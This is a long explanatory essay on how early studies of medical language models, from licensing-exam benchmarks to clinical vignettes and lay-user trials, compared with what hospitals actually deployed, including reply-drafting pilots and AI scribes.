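# The gap between studies of medical language models and their use in clinical practice

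## What had and had not been deployed by the end of 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests written in ordinary language by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for medicine, but it would answer medical questions and anyone with a browser could use it, so doctors and medical researchers soon began trying it.

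By March 2023, dozens of papers on ChatGPT in medicine had appeared, some reporting that it could pass a licensing exam. A review of those papers found no report of anyone using it in actual care. Other authors repeated this finding in October 2023, but by then it was out of date. How far out of date depends on what "deployed" means, because there are several stages between testing a model on exam questions and using it in patient care.

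### From exam question to patient

One task is answering a patient who writes through the clinic's website that their knee is better but their elbow now hurts.

The easiest way to test a medical language model is with exam questions. For example, the model reads a line about elbow pain, chooses the next step from four options, and is scored against an answer key. A fixed set of such questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. A test using vignettes, which are short written descriptions of real or invented patients, is a little closer to clinical practice. The model answers in its own words, and clinicians grade the answers.

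In a workflow experiment, the model does a clinical task outside actual care. Researchers give it the elbow message, either made up or stripped of identifying details, and ask for a reply. Raters judge the reply, but nobody sends it. Most research on this task has stopped there. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of machine-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of them using simulated or de-identified messages. Exam questions, vignettes and workflow experiments all count as studies here because they don't change any patient's care.

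A pilot is limited use of a tool with real patients, by chosen staff and for a set period, to learn whether it works. The elbow message comes from a pilot at UC San Diego Health in California, which Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) described in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. The model's draft expressed happiness about the knee and suggested that an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, writing that x-rays were unlikely to show very much without a fall or a blow and that a proper examination should come first. The researchers classed the draft's suggestion as clinical advice, which was outside the tool's scope, though a grader with an answer key might well have accepted it.

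Formal deployment means use in actual care that an institution has approved, supports and answers for. A tool that drafts replies to patients works the same way as before, but it is now part of the clinic's ordinary equipment, with training, technical support and no end date. Unsupervised use goes further, because the reply reaches the patient before any clinician has read it.

In informal use, a doctor skips the whole sequence by pasting the message into a public chatbot without the institution's approval. Usually nobody publishes anything about it.

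### A finding of March 2023, repeated in October

The claim that nothing had been deployed comes from *ChatGPT in healthcare* (Li, Dada and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review first posted as a preprint at the end of March 2023. Its search of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, used the single keyword "ChatGPT" and found 140 records up to 20 March 2023. The review excluded papers that were not in English, lacked full text, or had little to do with either ChatGPT or healthcare, as well as work on other language models.

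The finding rested on the 58 papers that remained. Li and colleagues sorted them by application (such as triage, medical education and clinical workflow) and by how much testing each contained. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 24 papers offered general comment, 16 added an example or two, and 18, fewer than a third, evaluated ChatGPT's answers to a substantial set of questions.

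Li and colleagues reported that every application in the papers they reviewed took place in a "laboratory environment". Researchers had typed exam questions, published vignettes or alerts from a hospital's record software into the chat window and judged the responses. None of the papers reported a deployment in a clinical setting.

This claim is hard to fault as a description of the 58 papers, but it is much weaker as a description of hospitals, because the review's method was unlikely to find contrary evidence. The review excluded products built on related models such as GPT-3, and it relied on PubMed, which is a poor source of information about which customers a company has.

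Yu and colleagues published their review on 20 October 2023 and repeated that none of the studies had reported actual deployment. Their own literature search ran until 15 July, but on this point they relied on the same 58 papers as the March finding. A reader who counts their statement as a second observation will think the absence of reported deployment lasted longer than it did.

### The calendar

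A few clinics were already using a language model when Li and colleagues closed their search on 20 March. *Digital health startup launches GPT-based Chrome extension to help clinicians with paperwork*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relayed news of 14 March that 20 clinics in the United States and France were using an early version of Copilot, a tool from the French company Nabla. Copilot used GPT-3 to transcribe video consultations and turn them into summaries, letters and prescriptions.

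Doctors were also signing up for a more ambitious tool, a chatbot that took a description of a patient and suggested diagnoses and a treatment plan. Glass Health, a small San Francisco company, had built it on ChatGPT. According to MPR News' *Doctors are drowning in paperwork. Some companies claim AI can help* (2023), the company counted 2,000 monthly active users in January and 4,800 in February. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of those users consulted it about real patients. Any such use without a hospital's approval was informal.

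Announcements from this period are easy to mistake for deployments. On 20 March, Nuance (2023), a Microsoft company that makes dictation software for doctors, announced a product for writing clinical notes that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than a week earlier. Selected customers would get a private preview that summer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft's Nuance integrates OpenAI's GPT-4 medical scribe software*.

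The most important announcement for hospitals came on 17 April, when Microsoft (2023) said that it and Epic would build OpenAI's models into Epic's electronic health record (EHR) software, where clinics and hospitals keep patient notes, orders and messages. Microsoft also said that UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were "starting to deploy" automatic drafts of replies to patients.

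The early deployments involved very few people. UNC Health, a North Carolina system that joined soon afterwards, planned to begin with five to ten physicians and a subset of "more administrative" messages. A person would always read and send the reply. UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* called the university's project a pilot and reported that a "small but growing number" of physicians had the drafts by June. The university's health system marked replies sent from these drafts as machine-generated and physician-reviewed. Fifty-two physicians in family and general internal medicine volunteered for the evaluation that Tai-Seale and colleagues ran that summer.

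In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in primary care and gastroenterology at Stanford from 10 July to 13 August 2023. Epic's software sent GPT-4 the patient's message, a few details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. Clinicians could start from the resulting draft or from a blank page. Drafts were available for 9,621 of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, but on average clinicians used only a fifth of the drafts available to them. Garcia and colleagues call this a "clinical practice deployment", but by the definitions above it was a pilot, because it was limited to chosen departments and a fixed evaluation period.

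Large-scale formal deployment began in the autumn, for a different task. In August, The Permanente Medical Group, which employs the doctors who treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, tested an AI scribe with 47 physicians for two weeks. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The group then bought licences for 10,000 physicians and staff, HealthLeaders reported. The product was Nabla's Copilot, which those 20 clinics had been using in March, and the group announced the rollout in October, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente rolls out Abridge's gen AI clinical tech across 40-hospital system*. The rollout went ahead in the same month that Yu and colleagues published their sentence about no deployment. In the ten weeks before Christmas, 3,442 physicians used the scribe in 303,266 patient encounters, and 968 of them used it more than 100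 times, according to AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*.

The claim therefore holds for 20 March 2023 if it means that no hospital had approved ChatGPT itself for use with patients. It was already false that day if it means that no clinic anywhere was using a language model in its work. By June, physicians in pilots were sending patients replies drafted by GPT-4, and from October one very large medical group had a formal deployment.

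By December, none of these institutions had approved the use of a model to advise on diagnosis or treatment, or let a model send patients replies that no one had read first. The Permanente scribe makes no decisions or recommendations about care, according to Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note taking*. The institutions all drew the same line between paperwork and advice, although the elbow draft shows that the separation was less strict in practice.

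### Why the papers showed nothing

Yu and colleagues attribute the absence to the "evidence-based and rigorous nature of healthcare and medicine", in which a technology must pass thorough testing before anyone uses it on patients. This is probably part of the reason, but two more ordinary causes are enough to explain the lack of literature in March 2023.

One reason studies were ahead of clinical use is that ChatGPT was only 110 days old on 20 March 2023. A researcher could test it on exam questions in a browser without ethics approval. To use it in the clinic, a hospital needed a contract, a lawful way to send patient data to the model, and a connection to its record software. The first such connection for Epic's record software was not announced until 17 April.

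Papers also lag behind practice. The Stanford pilot ended on 13 August 2023, and its results came out 220 days later, on 20 March 2024. If a hospital had started an identical five-week pilot on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT and published it at the same speed, the paper would have appeared around 12 August 2023. That would have been nearly five months after Li and colleagues ran their search, on 20 March 2023, and four weeks after Yu and colleagues ran theirs. A preprint could have been quicker, and many of the early evaluations were preprints. Still, a search of published papers in those months was unlikely to find a deployment even if one existed.

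The speed of what followed is also hard to reconcile with rigour as the explanation. Epic's first customers were turning on GPT-4 drafts about five weeks after the model's release. At Stanford, 14 clinicians tested the system's technical reliability before the pilot, which was the first assessment of the tool in clinical practice. Hospitals limited the risk by choosing a modest task and keeping a clinician between the draft and the patient, and they tested the tool while using it in patient care.

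### A prediction, and an older program

Li and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a ChatGPT with only general knowledge would ever enter clinical use, regardless of how it did in a given test. They thought models trained specially on biomedical text were more promising. They keep this view in the abstract of the 2024 journal version, at least for what they call critical clinical applications.

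If the prediction was about the public chatbot, it held through 2023, because the hospitals described above all used products that a vendor had built around a model. If it was about general-purpose models, as the argument for specialised ones implies, it was wrong within weeks. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and so is GPT-3.5, the model under ChatGPT at the time. By July, a version of GPT-3.5 was sorting patients' messages at Stanford so that GPT-4 could draft the answers. In October 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) stated that health systems "are deploying" language models for this purpose. The adaptation to medicine was mostly outside the model, in the instructions, the extract from the patient's record and the clinician at the end of the process.

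The reason Li and colleagues gave, that nobody had intended ChatGPT for clinical use, was better supported. Microsoft similarly said in a footnote to its April announcement that the service that brought GPT-4 into Epic was for general purposes, was not a medical device or diagnostic tool, and left customers responsible for meeting any regulations. Hospitals used it anyway, for work that its supporters could describe as clerical.

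Sara Murray, a physician and informatics officer at the University of California, San Francisco, made the better forecast. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Epic, Microsoft Partner on Generative AI-Powered Solutions* (2023), she said in a webinar on 17 February 2023 that the quickest path to language models at scale in healthcare would probably be for a company like Epic to work with a company like Microsoft. Epic and Microsoft announced such a partnership on 17 April. Murray based her forecast on how software gets into hospitals, and exam scores give very little information about that.

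The gap between test results and clinical use in medicine is older than language models. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program of several hundred if-then rules that questioned a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, identified the likely bacteria and recommended antibiotics. In 1979 the group published a test on ten cases of meningitis, in which eight specialists judged prescriptions from MYCIN and from Stanford physicians without knowing which were which. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five infectious-disease experts on the Stanford faculty. MYCIN never entered routine care. It ran on a large shared computer with no link to patients' records, so a doctor had to type the answers to its questions at a terminal, which could take half an hour per patient, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for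 a wrong prescription.

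## What the early studies of ChatGPT in medicine tested

Most researchers who tested ChatGPT on medicine in early 2023 used much the same method as MYCIN's testers had in 1979. They gave the program a written case or question, collected its answer and had somebody mark it. The studies differed in what the researchers typed in and how they marked the answers, and those choices explain a good part of the scores.

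### The licensing exam

Doctors in the United States take a three-part licensing exam, the USMLE. Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 CK covers clinical knowledge, and doctors usually take Step 3 after six months to a year of postgraduate training. The pass mark varies from year to year but is around 60%.

In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) took 376 sample questions from the exam's official website and removed those with images. They typed the remaining questions, about 350, into ChatGPT in three forms: without the answer options, exactly as printed, and as printed with an instruction to justify the answer. Two physicians marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled their disagreements.

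According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" on all three exams. Whether that is right depends on how indeterminate answers are treated. On Step 1 questions without answer options, ChatGPT scored 75.0% with indeterminate answers excluded and 45.4% with them included. For 119 questions, that works out to 54 right, 18 wrong and 47 with no clear answer. The table gives both percentages for every combination, starting with the one that excludes indeterminate answers.

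| | Options deleted | As printed | As printed, reasons demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 75.0 / 45.4 | 55.8 / 36.1 | 64.5 / 41.2 |
| Step 2 CK | 61.5 / 54.1 | 59.1 / 56.9 | 52.4 / 49.5 |
| Step 3 | 68.8 / 61.5 | 61.3 / 55.7 | 65.2 / 59.8 |

Six of the nine scores are above 60% on the generous count, and one is on the strict count. The strict count is fairer to compare with a pass mark, because a human candidate also gets no mark for failing to choose an answer.

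Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test at almost the same time in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*. For each of Steps 1 and 2, they used 100 questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, plus free sample questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam. They excluded questions with images or with answers in tables, and read each response to see which option ChatGPT had picked. ChatGPT scored 44% on Step 1 and 42% on Step 2 with the AMBOSS questions, and 64.4% and 57.8% with the official ones. The paper's claim of a passing score is based only on the 87 official Step 1 questions. On the AMBOSS questions for Step 1, ChatGPT correctly answered 9 of the 14 easiest and none of the 9 hardest.

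Both teams gave ChatGPT official sample questions for Step 1 as printed, and it scored 36.1% in one study and 64.4% in the other. The question sets were not identical, and Gilson and colleagues had no "indeterminate" category, but excluding the unclear answers raises the lower score only to 55.8%. The claim that ChatGPT passed the exam therefore rested on a borderline result that changed with the marking rules. The samples were also small. A score of 42% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* later reported 57.7% on 3,000 Step 2 questions from the same bank. The difference is larger than that margin, so the version of ChatGPT or the mix of questions probably mattered too.

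Even a clear pass would have left much of a doctor's work untested, because an exam question already provides the history and examination findings, includes the facts that matter and guarantees that one of the options is correct.

### Thirty-six published vignettes

*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 36 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette describes a patient's history, symptoms and examination, followed by questions in stages about which conditions to consider, which tests to order, what the diagnosis is and how to manage it. Three people each pasted every vignette into ChatGPT separately, leaving out questions that needed an image, and two scorers compared the responses with the Manual's answers. ChatGPT scored 71.8% overall.

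This figure is the share of individual decisions on which ChatGPT agreed with the Manual, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. If a question listed several tests and asked which were appropriate, ChatGPT could earn a point for each test on the list.

*Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians* shows how much scoring each answer option separately can raise reported accuracy. ChatGPT chose the right answer in 74 of 150 case challenges from the medical website Medscape, or 49%. When the paper scored all 600 answer options separately, giving credit for each wrong option ChatGPT didn't choose, its accuracy was 74%. Someone picking one of four options at random would score 25% by the first method and 62.5% by the second, because even a wrong pick leaves two of the four options correctly rejected. Random guessing would score differently on the Manual's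 questions, which allow several answers, but a score in the low seventies is less impressive than it looks.

The scores for the separate stages are more informative. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on listing possible diagnoses from the history and examination, and 76.9% on the final diagnosis, when it also had the test results. Rao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does better with more information. That is fair, but the vignette supplied the results whether or not ChatGPT had asked for the right tests. A doctor who orders the wrong test doesn't get the result of the right one. ChatGPT also recommended unnecessary tests, sometimes refused to name a diagnosis when it had enough information, and made mistakes with drug doses.

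### Letters and alerts

Two other studies looked at tasks closer to the paperwork that hospitals would soon give to language models. Both were workflow experiments.

For *Using ChatGPT to write patient clinic letters* (2023), Ali, Dobbs and colleagues made up 38 situations from a skin-cancer clinic. They gave ChatGPT shorthand instructions, some of which required it to apply national guidelines, and asked for a letter to the patient at a reading age of 11 to 12. Two clinicians scored the letters from 0 to 10. The median score for factual correctness was 7, but scores ranged from 1 to 9. Letters about melanoma, the most dangerous of the three skin cancers covered, scored on average 2.7 points lower for correctness than letters about basal cell carcinoma. The letters' reading age was 14 to 15. The study did not test the letters on patients or compare them with letters written by clinicians.

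The alert study was about clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient. For example, an alert might appear when a doctor orders a live vaccine for someone with a weakened immune system. Clinicians override or ignore about 90% of such alerts, often because the alert doesn't fit the patient. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), Liu, Wright and colleagues gave ChatGPT the rules behind seven alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and asked what exceptions to add. The suggestions were for the people who maintain the alerts, and ChatGPT received no patient's details.

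Five experts then rated ChatGPT's 36 suggestions, mixed in with 29 that Vanderbilt staff had made earlier, without being told which were which. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's suggestions scored 3.6 for relevance and the staff's scored 3.8. For the statement "I can accept this suggestion without edits", ChatGPT averaged 1.8 and the staff 2.8. Only two of ChatGPT's suggestions reached 3, and one recommended adding "etanerfigut", a drug that does not exist. But 9 of the 20 best-rated suggestions were ChatGPT's, so it was a decent source of ideas for an expert who would check them. The blinding was probably imperfect, since ChatGPT's suggestions were more than twice as long as the staff's. The study did not test whether clinicians ignored an alert less often after it was rebuilt.

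A later Vanderbilt study, *Why do users override alerts?*, used more realistic material. GPT-4 summarised comments that staff had written about real alerts, and experts rated its summaries as more complete and more useful than physicians' summaries. This was an easier task for a language model because the comments contained all the information required.

### Answers to strangers on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, wanted to see how well ChatGPT could answer patients' messages. ChatGPT did not meet the requirements of US health privacy law, so they couldn't use messages from a clinic. Instead, they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are health professionals. They drew 195 questions that a physician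 had answered there in October 2022, put each one to ChatGPT, and showed both answers, unlabelled and in random order, to three health professionals.

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of its answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Length explains some of the preference but apparently not all of it, since raters still chose ChatGPT 62.0% of the time over the longest quarter of physicians' replies. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT sympathised, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes and listed the symptoms that called for a doctor, but left out the phone number. All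 three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer. The raters were coauthors of the paper, and nobody separately checked the answers for factual accuracy.

The harder problem is that ChatGPT was compared with volunteers on Reddit, who write to strangers, have no medical record to look at and will never see the person again. Later studies suggest that this matters a great deal. The preference itself holds up well. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found it again in a large sample of online participants, who also rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who had. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, newer models did well on most of ten criteria when answering Reddit questions, while at least 45% of ratings of the physicians' replies were negative on nine of the ten.

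The result reversed when health professionals asked the questions and the subject was complicated drug treatment. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors three to eight times as often as the physicians' answers. Together, these studies are evidence that people prefer a chatbot's reply to a hurried-looking forum post, but they give much less reason to expect the same result against a doctor who has prepared an answer.

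### Why there were so many exams

Testing a model on an exam usually requires no ethics approval, patient data or hospital. An exam also comes with an answer key, and every doctor who reads the paper knows what passing means. Studies that use invented cases are nearly as free of those requirements, although Ali and colleagues did report ethics approval for their made-up letters.

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA, categorized 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. The most common subject, in 44.5% of the studies, was medical knowledge, such as the answers to licensing questions. Bedi and colleagues compare this to certifying a car for the road after a multiple-choice test. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care.

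They found only four studies of clinical note-taking, a task for which the Permanente group was already using its AI scribe. Researchers were mostly testing language models on tasks that hospitals were not using them for.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 187 evaluations up to November 2024. Only four of them, about 2%, tested a model in a real clinical setting. Forty-five used real patient data, and another 48 did not describe their data well enough to tell. A study can use real patient data without affecting anyone's treatment, because the records may be years old. About 90% of the evaluations were text-only, although ophthalmology relies heavily on images of the eye.

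Zhang and colleagues also tried to combine the results on diagnosis. The average accuracy was 59.4%, but the results varied so much between studies that this figure means little, and the older GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4.

Some early use in clinics appears in the exam papers, separate from the experiment itself. Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 350 exam questions, and in a few sentences near the end of their paper they mention that clinicians at AnsibleHealth had begun trying it. AnsibleHealth is an online lung clinic with which some of the researchers were affiliated. After removing identifying details, the clinicians used ChatGPT to write appeals to insurers, simplify radiology reports and get ideas on puzzling cases. The March 2023 review that found no deployment did not count this use.

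### Questions the model may have seen before

Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet. If that text includes a test question and its answer, which researchers call contamination, the model may be able to reproduce the answer without being able to work out a similar case. The people testing a model often don't know which web pages it was trained on.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions that are new to it, and it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the others, for a total of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. Memorisation adds 12 points to its test score but doesn't help it with a new patient.

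Kung and colleagues tried to avoid testing ChatGPT on questions it had seen in training. They chose questions released in June 2022, after its training text ended, and searched Google for a sample of them to check that the answers had not been online before 2022. These steps protect well against exact copies but less well against older questions that make the same point in slightly different words, so their statement that ChatGPT was "guaranteed" not to have seen the material is slightly too strong. *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions* excluded leaked questions from its main analysis.

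The vignettes are more likely to have been in ChatGPT's training data. Of the 36 in the MSD Manual, 34 were on the web before the training cutoff. OpenAI has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can say whether it included them, and the two newer vignettes are too few for a comparison. Rao and colleagues argue that possible exposure is "immaterial", because they were testing a tool as it exists and the Manual's answers represent good care. But the score is meant to indicate how ChatGPT would perform on other patients, so it matters a lot how the model got its answers. A score of 71.8% suggests that ChatGPT had not simply memorised everything, though it doesn't show how much lower the score would have been on unseen cases.

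### Tests of the model alone since then

Exam questions are now of little use for telling good models apart. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks found in a search that ended in August 2025. Leading models scored 84–90% on benchmarks of medical knowledge, and the review also cites a 96% score by OpenAI's o1-preview on one set of USMLE-style questions. Scores were 45–69% on benchmarks meant to resemble practice. The lowest was 46% on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult diagnostic cases. Scores were 60% on HealthBench, which uses 5,000 conversations and marking criteria developed by 262 physicians, and just under 70% on MedAgentBench, where a model carries out tasks in a simulated record system.

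Gong and colleagues call the difference a "knowledge-practice gap". Such a gap probably exists, but subtracting one range from the other doesn't measure it. The benchmarks differ in their questions, scoring rules and difficulty, and a score of 60% against a list of criteria doesn't mean that 60% of patients would get good advice. The review briefly mentions a better comparison, which kept the task the same and changed the format. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% with ordinary case vignettes and 62.7% when the model had to get the information through a conversation. All these scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap, as happened with the exams.

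The conversational format corrects one of the main faults of the 2023 vignettes, which gave the model a finished description instead of making it find out what was wrong. Microsoft took this further with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that it tested against generalist physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

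MAI-DxO's results are much stronger evidence of diagnostic ability than anything from 2023, because choosing the next test was part of the task, and the physicians faced the same cases and could look things up. The results on emergency cases are more useful than those on journal cases, since journals tend to publish unusual cases, which a hospital generalist would normally call a specialist about. MAI-DxO's lead was smaller on the emergency cases but still large, at 33 percentage points compared with 47.

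The patients were still simulated. No one had to examine a frightened person, notice that the story had changed since the morning, or decide whether to start treatment before the results came back. A correct diagnosis in a simulation can't show whether anyone would have recovered sooner. MAI-DxO also worked alone, whereas in a clinic or at home a person would choose what to tell the system and what to do with its answer. Language models' scores can fall sharply when real users make those choices.

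## Why test scores fall when people use the model

People who cite a benchmark score as evidence about patients are using it to forecast how the model will perform in use. The evaluation–deployment gap is the error in that forecast, calculated as the model's performance in use minus its score in the test. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $R_D(f) - R_B(f)$, where $f$ is the model, $D$ the deployment and $B$ the benchmark. If a model gets 95% of cases right in a test, and the people who consult it get 34% right, the gap is −61 percentage points.

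Those two figures come from a trial at the University of Oxford, in which members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about an illness.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK, recruited between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to choose it.

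Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant who named at least one condition on that list scored a point, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. The scenarios also included details that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

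Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. Three used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. No group of people using those models scored above 34.5% on conditions or 44.2% on the course of action. The control group chose the course of action about as well as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using the models named one, roughly 46% of the control group did.

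Later papers usually quote the fall from 95% to 34% in naming the condition. The fall in choosing the right course of action was only about 12 points, mainly because the models alone were not very good at it. This second measure probably matters more to people's safety, because it covers decisions such as whether to call an ambulance.

Bean and colleagues found some of what went wrong by reading 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

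Participants often left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions. One participant said they went along with the chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

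### Which assumptions fail

Raman and colleagues argue that a benchmark score carries over to actual use only if certain assumptions hold, and that benchmarks rarely state them. They split the gap into a sum:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Each $\Gamma_a$ is the change in performance caused by assumption $a$ being false. If every assumption holds, all the terms are close to zero and the benchmark score is a good forecast. Raman and colleagues offer the sum as an approximation for ranking assumptions by importance.

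They call assumptions about the conversation "task assumptions." A benchmark may rest on the assumption that the person writing the query knows which facts matter, as a doctor does, and includes everything in a single message. But patients leave things out and go back and forth with the chatbot.

One outcome assumption is that the model's answer is the final decision, although in practice a person reads the answer and decides. Another is that what a study measures is a good substitute for what matters. This assumption failed in a study by Abaluck and colleagues, where health workers liked a model's help but got no better at choosing whom to test.

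Researchers can check a task assumption by collecting real conversations and comparing them with those in the benchmark. Formally, they test the hypothesis that the two sets of prompts and responses come from the same distribution, $P_B = P_D$. If patients write vaguer messages than the benchmark contains, the difference is visible in the text, and researchers can use patients' messages to build a better benchmark.

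Transcripts can't be used to check assumptions about outcomes because they stop when the user closes the chat. Two people could have identical conversations, after which one calls an ambulance and the other goes to bed. To find out how often each happens, researchers have to follow users after the chat, preferably in a randomised trial.

### From 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues applied their formula to the Oxford data on naming conditions, relaxing one assumption at a time.

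| What changes | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model gets a complete case written by physicians | 95% | |
| Laypeople write the query, in one message | 83% | 12 |
| The conversation runs over several turns | 64% | 19 |
| A person makes the final decision | 34% | 30 |

The paper quotes the losses as positive numbers, although they would be negative in the formula. The task assumptions account for 31 points (12 + 19) and the outcome assumptions for the other 30, so the paper concludes that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

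A longer conversation made results worse, even though it gave the model a chance to ask for missing information. The transcripts suggest some reasons. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which left the model little room to raise anything else. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details.

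The even split between task and outcome is much less reliable than it looks. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each step depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions, but say that the total for the task assumptions stays the same. The total stays the same only if the human decision always comes last.

Suppose the effect of the human decision were calculated first, using the same data. In the table, people ended up with a correct answer about 53% as often as the model did (34 ÷ 64). At the same rate, people given the model's answers to complete cases would score 0.53 × 95 = 50%. The human decision would then lower the score by 45 points, nearly three quarters of the gap, while the wording of the query and the extra turns would together lower it by only 16. Nobody ran that experiment, and people might do better or worse than 53% with those answers.

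The boundary between the two halves is also blurry. Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, a little more than the 64% in the table. They counted any mention, even if the chatbot also suggested two wrong conditions. A user who then picks a wrong one has made a mistake, but a clearer answer might have prevented it, and researchers could score clarity from the transcript. A benchmark may therefore be able to measure some of the 30 "outcome" points. Raman and colleagues accept that their categories are the ends of a spectrum and that results from one trial may not generalise.

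The trial also differed from ordinary use because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms from a written description. Someone who is really ill can answer questions about how the pain feels and has a stronger reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. It isn't clear whether the gap would be larger or smaller for real patients.

### Hospital records, then and now

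The models in the Oxford trial are old by now, and parts of the gap have since shrunk, most clearly in gathering information from hospital records.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an American emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The database's terms prohibited sending records to OpenAI or Google, so the researchers tested Llama 2 and models derived from it, some of which had matched ChatGPT on licensing exams.

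In one version of the test, each model received all the information at once. In the other, it started with the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. Both versions used the same patients and models, so the drop came from having to gather the information.

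The models often diagnosed patients without requesting essential information. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients. Even when given the normal range for a blood test, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low results as low. Doctors who received all the information for a sample of 80 patients gave the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, much more often than any model.

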